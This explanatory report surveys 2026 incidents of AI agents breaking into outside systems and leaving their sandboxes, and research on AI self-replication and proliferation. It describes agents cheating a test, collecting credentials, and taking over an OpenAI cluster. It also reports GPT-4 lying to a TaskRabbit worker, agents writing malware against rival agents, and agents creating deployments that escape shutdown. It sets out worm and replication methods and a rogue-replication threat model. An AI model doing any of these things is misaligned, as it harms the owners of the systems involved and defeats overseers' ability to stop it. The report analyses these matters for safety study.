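- An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.
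- Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the last step of some forms but submitted them, because it expected another confirmation page.
- Mythos 5 twice used access tokens from public websites to get data that normally costs money.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact". They are still useful evidence because most did not involve a hacking exercise. An agent trying to finish a calculation has no reason to think that breaking into a server is part of the job.

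### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

News reports use "rogue" and "escaped" for all of these incidents, although the agents did quite different things. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) separates four types and says the first two in this table have happened, while the other two are still hypothetical.

| Type | Meaning | Cases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Getting into someone else's system without permission | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face; Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models at other organisations |
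| Breaking out | Getting past the barriers around the agent's own environment | OpenAI's agents leaving their sandboxes |
| Full escape | Continuing to run where the developer can no longer stop it | None known |
| Insider infiltration | Working inside an organisation and secretly turning its trust and access against it | None known |

An agent can break into other systems without escaping its test environment. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests did so, because their internet connection was already open. Simonnet writes that agents "escaped" their test environments at four organisations, but using an open connection isn't an escape in this classification. The distinction matters for prevention because closing the connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, whereas OpenAI had closed the direct connection and its agents found another route.

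OpenAI's agents did not fully escape. They controlled Hugging Face's servers remotely, but the models still ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end the activity by stopping the runs. The takeover of the OpenAI cluster comes closest to insider infiltration, since the agents were already inside the company's research environment. But OpenAI was testing them in sandboxes and had not given them a trusted role in running that cluster.

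### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Some critics object that "rogue" shifts blame from companies to their software. Higgins (2026) makes this argument in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, responding to OpenAI's September disclosures, which included agents that had got into Australian and US government databases. In his view, OpenAI doesn't seem to have forbidden them to do so. A commentator quoted by Fortune similarly said Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The objection is much weaker for OpenAI's July incident, in which agents defeated controls meant to keep them offline.

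The computer scientist Vishal Misra and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade blame training incentives and lax security. Horatau (2026) makes the security argument in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but let them all reach one shared service with a network connection, which he calls "just bad design". Browser makers assume a sandbox will eventually fail, so they put more barriers behind it. Horatau says OpenAI didn't make that assumption, even though it was testing models it had trained to find weaknesses. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress says in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* that researchers "essentially triggered" the incident by assigning about 200 impossible tasks.

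OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about agents that can take dangerous actions without human direction. METR's Ajeya Cotra and her co-investigators consider it misalignment because the agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told CBS News the incident was clear evidence that nobody yet knows how to build such systems safely.

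These accounts are mostly compatible. Training incentives are one explanation of how a model becomes misaligned, and OpenAI's own report gives it. Weak security explains how far the agents got. In a better sandbox, the same agents would probably have kept looking for a way out without finding one. If the agents had stopped when they got stuck, the flaws in Artifactory would have done no harm that July, though a human attacker might have found them later.

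The two sides disagree about what to expect next. If broken tests and careless network design are the whole problem, companies can solve it by fixing both, but if the problem also lies in the models, agents that get stuck on other tasks will look for ways around other barriers. The university server break-in supports the second view, because a different company's model did it to finish an ordinary calculation. But OpenAI's hundredfold reduction shows that the surrounding software and instructions strongly affect how often a model behaves this way.

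The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* examines whether the incidents support the larger claim that advanced AI may become impossible to control. The incidents give that claim only limited support. For days, OpenAI did not notice that it had lost control of what its agents were doing, but it regained control soon after it looked.

### Was this resource acquisition?

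Resource acquisition means gaining money, computing power, accounts or credentials beyond those supplied for a task. OpenAI's agents did this when they collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems, code repositories and internal messaging. They also ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and stored their files using someone else's account with another company. In addition, they took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for further attacks.

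The agents also combined the resources that OpenAI had given them. Each had a limited computing budget for its own task, but the message board let them divide the work and reuse one another's results. Agents that had almost used up their budgets came under pressure to run experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would teach the others something about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone.

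To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address. The first email provider it tried required a phone number. Mythos 5 tried several times to get money for one and failed, then found a free provider that didn't require a number.

The agents used all of these resources for the task, including Hugging Face's servers, which they used to cheat the test. They were not trying to build up wealth or computing power for its own sake, whereas an agent in a separate case mined cryptocurrency without permission. But their actions became less tied to the task as the attack went on. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own assignments and were gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

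Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. A week later, agents in another test used keys the earlier agents had left behind to regain control of Artifactory. But nobody has shown that any of OpenAI's agents copied its own weights out of the company's systems (self-exfiltration) or kept running after the company shut it down. Anthropic reported that Claude had not copied itself out in any of the three incidents it disclosed in July.

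## The argument that AI could replicate itself at scale

When OpenAI's agents took over servers at Hugging Face, the models kept running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them. A system that had set up working copies of itself elsewhere would be harder to stop. Some AI safety researchers argue that such copies could pay for their own computers, multiply, and become too numerous and scattered for anyone to remove. People discussing this risk often use "copying itself" to mean any of three different things.

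### Exfiltration, replication and proliferation

Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights out of its controllers' systems. A model that uploads its weights to an outside storage account has exfiltrated itself, but there is no second working system until somebody runs those weights.

Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. The copy needs the weights, a harness and hardware that can run them. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition but adds that the system must do this without human supervision. An agent can replicate without exfiltrating anything, for example by installing its open-weight model on a second server that belongs to the same user.

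Self-proliferation is repeated self-replication by an AI system using resources it acquires itself. Because the system obtains the money or computing power for each new copy, it can keep replicating after its original owner stops paying.

The older term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) comes from ARC Evals, the testing team that later became METR. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) lists four things an ARA-capable system can do by itself: make money, turn money into computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and change strategy when something fails. ARA therefore covers slightly more than self-proliferation, which doesn't require a system to improve itself. ARA doesn't require self-exfiltration, because the team wanted a standard that would still be useful after someone had leaked or stolen a model's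 weights.

### Hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply when a model copies everything it needs to a new machine, but many real and proposed systems copy only some of it.

| Case | What reaches the new machine | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| An agent downloads its own model's public weights and starts a second copy | Weights and harness | Self-replication |
| A fixed script spreads and downloads public weights wherever it lands | The script and the weights | A worm that carries a model |
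| An agent copies its prompt and harness, and rents the model through an API | Prompt and harness | A partial copy |
| A worm asks a model on a distant server what to do next | The worm's code | A self-replicating worm, but not a self-replicating model |

An agent that downloads its own model from a public website and sets it up is replicating itself. If a script downloads the same file from the same site by following fixed steps, and the model makes no decisions, then the script is copying the model and the model is not replicating itself. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic study, also allows an AI worm either to carry its weights or to download them again from a public site.

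An agent that rents access to a model can start many new instances that have the same instructions and behave much like the original, but the company that sells access keeps the weights and can stop every instance by closing the accounts they use. That control weakens if the agent can switch between companies, and it disappears if the agent can fall back on an open-weight model running on hardware it controls. The agent can then copy the weights as well as the instructions, even if its prompt stays the same.

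*Mind Viruses* (2026) examines an even lighter form of copying, in which a block of text contains instructions for each agent that reads it to save the text in its own files and pass it on word for word. Only the text is copied, not the agents or their model weights, and the agents can run different models.

A test by Zhou and Freeman is a real example of the distant model. They tasked a worm with spreading through eight simulated devices and setting up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, the large open-weight model that directed the operation, was too big to run on the devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the targets. It was therefore spreading a different model rather than itself, and switching off its server would have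 stopped it.

CleverHans Lab, a security research group, built a worm that is harder to classify. Its weaker machines send their queries to more powerful machines that the worm has already taken over, so the network contains its own model and needs no outside server. If the worm also installs that model on each new powerful machine, the network replicates itself, even though most of its machines could not do so alone.

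A copy doesn't have to be exact, either. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested models that reproduce by changing their own weights as they copy them, or by training a "child" on text they have written. Small models could reproduce in these ways and improve over generations. Hintze thinks that training a successor on a large model's own text is technically and economically infeasible for now. The worry about large numbers of copies is therefore mostly about ordinary copying, which needs no training.

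*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a server program that pays for its next server in Bitcoin on a commercial marketplace. Although the program sustains its own copying this way, it is self-replicating software rather than self-proliferating AI unless the copies include an AI model.

### The ARC Evals tests

Concern about replication led to some of the first tests of language models as agents. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let ARC Evals test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes a now-famous episode. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether they were talking to a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker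 solved the puzzle.

GPT-4 had more help than most retellings suggest. It couldn't operate a web browser, so a researcher carried out its browsing commands. The episode still showed that an agent could get around a missing ability by hiring a person who had it, and that it might lie to do so. But ARC Evals found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating and acquiring resources by itself.

Kinniment and colleagues then ran more systematic tests. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each one twelve tasks, for 48 runs in all. The tasks included creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open model on a rented server, and writing a script that would restart the agent whenever its machine restarted. All of them were meant to be easier than ARA, so an agent that failed most of them could hardly manage ARA itself.

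The agents ARC Evals tested completed only the easiest tasks. They often wrote plausible plans and carried out single steps, but they could not recover when something went wrong. One agent, assigned to get a consenting student's password with a phishing email, researched a different person with the same name. In another run, a CAPTCHA stopped the agent's browsing session, and it found no way to finish the task. ARC Evals concluded that the agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), but that the results couldn't rule it out for the next generation of models.

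These tests deliberately measured only ability, so they don't show whether a model would choose to replicate. When a model refused a step, a researcher replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let it continue. The phishing run needed ten of these replacements, about 6% of the agent's actions. Replacing refusals was a reasonable way to find out what a malicious user could get from a model after removing its safeguards.

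### The argument in five premises

METR developed the argument in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It describes agents that no human controls, which earn money, buy computing power with it, and avoid being shut down as their numbers grow. METR found no decisive barrier to a very large population of such agents. The argument has five premises:

1. The weights of a capable model are obtainable.
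2. Someone launches the system for this purpose, or it acts on its own initiative.
3. It can copy itself to new machines.
4. It can keep acquiring money or computing power.
5. Copies multiply faster than people remove them.

If all five hold for the same system, a large population of copies could persist outside human control. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety group Palisade Research, makes a stronger claim in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* (2026). He believes it will soon be impossible to shut down a rogue AI, because it could spread copies of itself across thousands of computers.

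The argument's five premises are not independent. A model that is good at working with unfamiliar computers will probably be better at copying itself, earning money and repairing copies that fail, so progress in one general skill makes three of the premises more likely. Treating the premises as independent can therefore make the argument seem too weak, even when each premise is fairly plausible. For example, if each had an even chance of being true and they were independent, all five would hold only about 3% of the time.

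Some premises are also harder to meet than others. Only one person or agent among millions has to launch the system, but it then has to keep multiplying for months while security companies and governments respond. What counts as "capable" in the first premise depends on how much skill the later steps require. Obtaining the weights is trivial if a small public model can copy itself and cover its own costs, but if only the best models can, somebody has to get hold of weights that a company is guarding.

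### What catastrophe would also require

A large population of AI copies could exist outside human control without causing a catastrophe, just as old computer worms can circulate for years as a nuisance. To cause one, the copies must also do something very harmful, whether as a goal or as a side effect of pursuing money, and have enough skill or numbers to do it on a catastrophic scale. Defenders, who can use AI systems of their own, must also fail to limit the damage in time.

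Kinniment and colleagues describe several ways that having many copies might make up for an AI's limited skill. Thousands or millions of copies could commit ordinary crimes such as blackmail and ransomware attacks on a huge scale, or pay people to commit crimes for them. They could also spend their income on improving themselves, perhaps by training more capable successors or by becoming better at designing biological weapons. Scaled-up crime requires little beyond what criminals' AI agents already do, but self-improvement requires much more because training a better model costs far more than running an existing one.

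A more modest version of the argument rests on uncertainty. Testers can estimate what one agent will do in a week on a known computer, but they have no good way to estimate what a million copies might do over several years after changing their own harnesses and sharing what they learn. This uncertainty is a reason to worry about such a population, but it doesn't make any specific disaster likely.

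### Can anyone get the weights?

For many models, anyone with an internet connection can. The important question is how far these models trail the best closed ones.

*SoK* (2026), a review of language models in software security research, found that open-weight models tend to match closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks about eight months later, with a range of 5.4 to 10 months. It also found that open-weight systems reached a capable standard at finding software flaws and confirming they are real about 10 months after the first system of any kind did, and an expert standard after about a year. The gap may therefore be longer for demanding work than benchmark scores suggest.

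These figures are broadly consistent with the four to seven months that AISI estimated for cyber tasks. They imply that public models will probably be able to do what closed models can do now within about a year, as long as companies keep releasing strong models. This is an extrapolation, and security benchmarks cover only some of the skills a self-sustaining system would need. Public models may be further behind in others, such as those needed to run an online business for months.

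A model's trained refusals also matter less when its weights are public. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can remove them. Someone who wants such a model to replicate itself does not have to persuade it to comply, as the espionage group of 2025 did with Claude.

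The most capable models are harder to obtain. Their weights stay on their developers' servers unless someone steals them, an insider leaks them, or the model exfiltrates itself. Size gives developers some protection. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some frontier models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fill 5 terabytes and take about 11 hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A company that monitors or limits outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing the transfer.

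The large size of model weights helps prevent theft only if someone is monitoring for it, and the agents' takeover of an OpenAI cluster in July 2026 gives some reason to doubt that anyone would be. Nobody has shown that any weights left the company. But the agents were trying to pass a test and didn't need the weights, so even if they took none, that is only weak evidence that they couldn't have.

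### Launching it deliberately

Some AI models have already replicated themselves when researchers told them to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research used a single prompt to instruct an agent to break into a server on a test network and set up a full copy of the model and its harness there. No human intervened after that. Anyone who wants to launch such a system outside a laboratory could give a similar instruction to an open-weight model.

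According to Nolan, the open-source developer Gregory Kurtzer objected to Zhou and Freeman's study because the researchers' own software launched the programs and explicitly told them to spread. This would be a serious flaw in a test of whether models replicate on their own initiative. It matters much less if the concern is deliberate launch, because a malicious user would do the same. Kurtzer also objected that the target machines required no login, which affects how much the test can show about copying.

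Finding someone willing to launch a replicating model is not enough for the argument, because the copies must also end up outside human control. Most criminals want to keep control, since someone who builds a network of hijacked machines to make money gains nothing if the copies keep the earnings. Vandals, extremists and overconfident experimenters are the most likely to release a system with no off switch, but there are fewer of them. A criminal could also lose control by accident, for instance by being arrested while the copies keep paying for their own servers.

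Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026) reports that security experts generally consider human attackers a more immediate worry than rogue AI systems on the internet. This is reassuring about the motives of today's models, but it does little to weaken the second premise, because a human attacker can satisfy it.

### Would a model start by itself?

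In their "Agent Matrix" study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents copy themselves without being told to. They ran 21 models as services on a cluster of computers, with ten trials per model in each of two situations. In the first, the agent had to keep its service healthy while requests from users piled up. In the second, they told the agent that the cluster might shut down instances of the service to save resources, and that it should keep the service continuously available. They didn't mention replication in either set of instructions, but the agents had a tool that could start new instances.

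The main measure was overuse, the share of trials in which an agent started more instances than the job required. Another was how often an agent in the second situation created a separate deployment that the process shutting down instances could not reach.

| Model | Overuse under heavy load | Overuse when instances were shut down | Created a separate deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
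| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. Their results do show that agents often take more than a task needs, and that the same model can behave very differently depending on the situation. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was very restrained under heavy load but among the least restrained models when its service was under threat.

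The term "self-replication" overstates most of this behaviour. Starting more instances is the normal way to handle heavy traffic, and the first task counted as complete only when the agent had at least three. The closed models also ran on their developers' servers, so their weights never reached the cluster. A new instance of a Claude agent was another copy of a service that called the same remote model, which does not meet the researchers' own definition of self-replication.

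The separate deployments are more worrying because they undid a decision by whoever was running the cluster. The agents chose this method themselves, but they had been instructed to keep the service available despite the reductions.

In another version of the heavy-load test, the researchers forbade the agents from using any of the cluster's resources. The share of trials in which o4-mini made a copy fell from 90% to 20%, while Qwen3 32B without reasoning still made one in 90%. The researchers write that the Claude models stopped entirely, but their results show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every trial. When the researchers added a threat to replace any agent that failed, o4-mini's rate rose to 30%. They interpret this as a sign that self-preservation can override a rule, but with ten trials, the rise is only one more trial in which o4-mini made a copy.

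The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) was more reassuring. It found no evidence that any of the more than 30 advanced systems the institute had tested since November 2023 had tried to replicate spontaneously, although the models had become much better at simplified replication tasks. This is compatible with the Agent Matrix results if "spontaneously" excludes an agent that starts more instances to finish an assigned job. The finding covers models released up to October 2025, which were less capable and had less freedom to act than those of late 2026.

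Newer cases don't include a clear example of self-replication either. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected incidents from public sources. In one, an agent called JARVIS had too much work and deployed a second agent, VISION, on a cloud server without asking its user. The researchers call this effectively self-replicating, but JARVIS created a helper with a new name, and the summary of the incident doesn't show that it copied any weights.

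Anthropic saw another near miss when it gave three Claude agents conflicting jobs on the same machine. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. According to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026), some agents asked a human for help, while others disabled their rivals' accounts and, though nobody had suggested it, wrote self-replicating malware to stop them. The malware multiplied, but TechRadar does not report that any agent copied its own model.

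Futurism mentions a simulated test in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after being told it would be shut down. This is closer to replication for its own sake, though researchers had built the scenario to provoke it. By contrast, no one has shown that the agents that broke into real companies in 2026 set up copies of themselves there. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a copy would not have helped the models finish their exercises.

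Today's agents seem to copy things when copying is useful for their task. The second premise therefore doesn't require a model with a lasting wish to multiply. An agent with a long-running job, a budget and a warning that its server may be shut down could have enough reason to set up a replacement elsewhere. Researchers have tested the early stages of this situation with weaker models on clusters they controlled, but have far less evidence about how the strongest models would behave over weeks.

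The easiest way to satisfy the first two premises is for a person to launch an open-weight model, but that model would be worse than a frontier model at the later steps of copying itself and earning money. A frontier model would first have to be stolen or escape on its own.

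## Whether models can copy themselves to new machines

An agent that sets up a copy of itself on someone else's computer has to complete five steps:

1. Find a suitable machine.
2. Get permission to run programs on it, by logging in, renting it or breaking in.
3. Move its weights there, or download them again.
4. Install software that can run the model.
5. Start a new agent that works without the original.

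Models have now completed each of these steps in laboratory tests. But researchers usually did some of the work beforehand, so a 90% success rate in one study can be less impressive than a 33% rate in another.

Installing the software can be difficult. The machine needs an inference server, a program that loads the weights into memory and answers requests. The server has to be compatible with the machine's processor, memory and operating system, and a human programmer can spend hours fixing a mismatch.

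### Tests that supplied the access

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could clone themselves. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B a harness that let them work with the operating system, then told them to replicate. Llama produced a separate, working copy in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the models often shut down the conflicting programs or restarted the machine.

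The same group soon ran a larger test, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which gave each of 32 models ten trials in the same harness. The target was an isolated software environment on a physical server, with only basic software installed. The agent already had access to the target, but the researchers gave the agent no procedure to follow. It had to work out which files made up its own system, copy them across, install whatever was missing, and start both the model and the agent program. A trial succeeded if both ran on the target and answered requests, and if the copy could keep running after the original stopped.

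Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves successfully. The smallest used a model with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer. Larger models tended to do better, with success rates rising from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion, but Qwen 2.5 32B also reached 70%. Pan and colleagues found some successful runs under harsher conditions, such as when the target had a restricted network connection or too little disk space.

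These results seemed to contradict reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that their own models could complete only a few of the main tasks involved in replication. The best models in the Fudan test were weaker, by public rankings, than the ones those companies had tested. Pan and colleagues point out that the companies had not published enough detail about their harnesses for anyone to repeat the tests. The Fudan harness prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and to state what it still lacked, which may have helped.

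The two sets of tests also measured different things. The companies scored a range of separate skills, while the Fudan agents had one task and never had to break into a machine or pay for one. The Fudan studies show that a fairly ordinary open-weight model can set itself up on a second computer that someone has provided, but they provide little evidence about whether it could obtain that computer itself.

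### Testing the parts separately

The UK's AI Security Institute instead tested the components of replication one at a time. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides replication into four areas: acquiring resources, exfiltrating weights, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running. The benchmark has 20 families of tasks. Depending on how they are divided, these contain 86 tasks (in the paper) or 201 (in the institute's online summary). An agent could attempt each task without having completed any of the others.

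Black and colleagues tested five advanced models and concluded that none could carry out the whole process of self-replication. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families.

If the attempts are independent, an agent given ten of them needs a success rate of only about 7% per attempt to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that has to complete the components in sequence can also fail at any of them, though it may be able to retry, so it is hard to estimate its chance of replicating from high scores on separate tasks.

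The institute's later results have the same limitation. The models it tested succeeded on 5% of replication tests in 2023 and 60% in 2025, as Palisade Research notes in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. This is rapid progress, but the tasks were simplified, so a 2025 model didn't necessarily have a 60% chance of copying itself to a stranger's computer.

While the scores were rising, two developers gave replication a smaller role in their safety policies. Anthropic had listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release.

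### Breaking in before copying

Palisade's study, published in May 2026, combined hacking and copying in a single test. The agent started on one machine and received the address of another, which ran a web application with a security flaw. Its single prompt was to break in, find login details for the server, and install a working model and harness there. The agent had ordinary Linux tools and could run commands without approval. It had to identify the flaw, work out how to exploit it, and decide how to move and install the model. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests.

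The table shows the results on the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused.

| Model directing the attack | Model it installed | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5 122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5 122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5 122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5 122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
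| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5 122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Excluding refusals raises some models' success rates considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate would be 15% if refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.6 refused only four times, and its rate would fall from 81% to about 72%. Excluding refusals is right for a test of ability. The Qwen models' refusals were also inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task.

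Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and almost none of that came from better hacking. Opus 4 had already taken full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time. It usually transferred the weights and often started the inference server, but the server rarely answered requests. Opus 4.6 rarely failed at any stage. The targets were easy to break into, so these models had little room to improve at hacking. They mainly got better at moving and configuring a large piece of software without getting stuck.

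Qwen3.6 27B had more trouble breaking in. It took control of the target in 28 of 48 runs and produced a working copy in 16 of those. The larger Qwen3.5 122B often failed after breaking in but before copying itself. The harness was designed so that the first agent would pass the login details to a second, which would do the copying to avoid overloading the first agent's limited working memory. In half of the runs where Qwen3.5 122B had taken full control, the second agent never started. Palisade had not tuned the harness for these models, so their success rates might rise with better software, even with the same weights.

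### Whose weights did they copy?

The Claude and GPT agents installed copies of another model, Qwen3.5 122B, rather than copies of themselves. They ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers put a copy of Qwen on the starting machine. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 could break into a server and install another company's public model. If Anthropic had switched off Opus 4.6, the Qwen copy would have kept working, but there would have been no copy of Claude on any new machine.

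Palisade included these models to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up, which is a reasonable use of the result. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to ten months, as estimates for security tasks suggest, some should match Opus 4.6 by about the end of 2026.

Qwen3.6 27B and GPT-5.4 both scored 33%, but it is less clear that Qwen3.6 27B "matches" GPT-5.4, as Palisade puts it. GPT-5.4 had to install a model of about 119 gigabytes, while Qwen3.6 27B had to install only itself, which fits on a single graphics processor. The two models also used different harnesses. GPT-5.4 had only 36 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

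In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the first machine. In some, it found the model on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there, though nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

### A chain of four machines

Palisade tested whether copies of a model could replicate themselves again, since a copy that answers requests might not be able to attack other machines. It saved the state of machines on which Qwen3.5 122B had installed itself, started the copies, and directed them at new targets with different vulnerabilities. The copies produced further working copies in 9% of runs at the second stage and 6% at the third. They kept most of the original's ability to break into machines, and most failures happened afterwards, while moving or starting the model.

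In those runs, the researchers' software restarted the process at every stage. The researchers then removed that help in a demonstration with four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They launched Qwen3.6 27B on the Canadian machine with a single prompt. The agent broke into the American machine, transferred its own weights and harness, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the machine in Finland, and the next copy to the machine in India. Each break-in required exploiting a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

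This fully meets the definition of self-replication, because the model copied its own weights and each copy could work alone. It proves that such a chain is possible, but is little evidence of how often one would succeed. At a 33% success rate per machine, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts.

The researchers had also removed most of the obstacles that an agent would meet outside a laboratory:

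- Each target had a flaw that was easy to exploit, and no firewall, monitoring or other defence.
- The agents never had to look for a victim, because the researchers had set up each machine so that the same name led to the next target.
- The web applications contained login details for their own servers, which real ones rarely do.
- Every target had a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model.

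Palisade expects the main practical obstacle to be finding machines that have such a processor, are reachable and are vulnerable. Few servers on the internet currently meet all three conditions.

The easy flaws matter more for some models than for others. In the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a far better protected network in every completed run, so weak defences would not explain its success at breaking in. But Astra would have to get its weights off OpenAI's servers before it could copy itself. Qwen3.6 27B can copy itself freely, but it failed to break into an easy target in 20 of 48 runs. No published test has combined the hacking skill of the best closed models with free access to their own weights.

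### A worm that finds its own targets

The worm from CleverHans Lab, whose weaker machines send their queries to more powerful ones, searches for its own victims. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The team, which includes the security researcher Nicolas Papernot, modelled this on a company network, with servers, workstations and small connected devices running many versions of Linux and Windows.

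The worm started on one machine, without a map of the network or a list of its vulnerabilities. An open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor, controlled the worm. Over seven days, the worm had to find other machines, work out how each was vulnerable, break in, and launch a new agent there without human help. An infection counted only if an independent agent was running on the new machine.

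Over 15 runs, the worm took full control of an average of 23.1 machines and launched agents on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

Only 44% of individual break-in attempts succeeded. In most failures, the agent had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable method but wrote bad commands or code. The worm made up for this by retrying, since another agent could attack the same machine later with a different plan. RepliBench's allowance of ten attempts, which is generous for a single agent, may therefore be realistic for a worm that nobody is trying to stop.

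The harness supplied much of the expertise, as the Incalmo toolkit did for earlier models. The model often made errors when it tried to install its own software, so the researchers wrote tools that packaged the program, installed its dependencies and launched it. With these tools, 88% of successful break-ins led to a new agent. The model still had to deal with problems the tools couldn't handle, such as missing permissions or conflicting software. But the 88% measures the combined performance of the model and the tools, while Palisade's agents had to manage the installation with general-purpose software.

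In the main experiment, the worm also spread without copying its model's weights. The agent program reached 20 machines, but every agent sent its queries to a shared pool that the researchers had set up because they had only 30 graphics processors for many simultaneous runs. Guan and colleagues say the shared pool didn't increase the number of machines the worm reached, but may have made it spread faster than it would have from a single starting machine.

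The researchers tested the missing step separately, on machines with their own graphics processors. The worm installed the model, started it and launched a new agent in 22 of 32 attempts (69%), so it did replicate itself in this smaller test. Together, the two results make it likely that the worm could complete the whole process on a network like the original one of 33 machines, although no single run showed this. Only five of those machines stood in for computers with a graphics processor, so most infected machines would still have depended on a few others.

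Conventional worms have spread through networks for decades, but each one carries a fixed set of attacks. To see whether this worm could learn new ones, the researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. When the worm could read public information about those flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The agent occasionally rewrote its own code after a failure, though nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers therefore confirmed each infection with separate checks of the machines instead of relying on the agent's logs, which makes their counts more trustworthy. The setting was still very favourable to the worm, because every target had at least one planted flaw and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The result therefore can't show how well the worm would spread on a network where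 vulnerable machines are rare.

### Copying onto cheap devices

A worm that needs data-centre hardware can spread to few machines. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman examined whether models could also run on cheap consumer devices, which are far more common and often badly protected. They ran several experiments, which some news coverage made sound like a single achievement.

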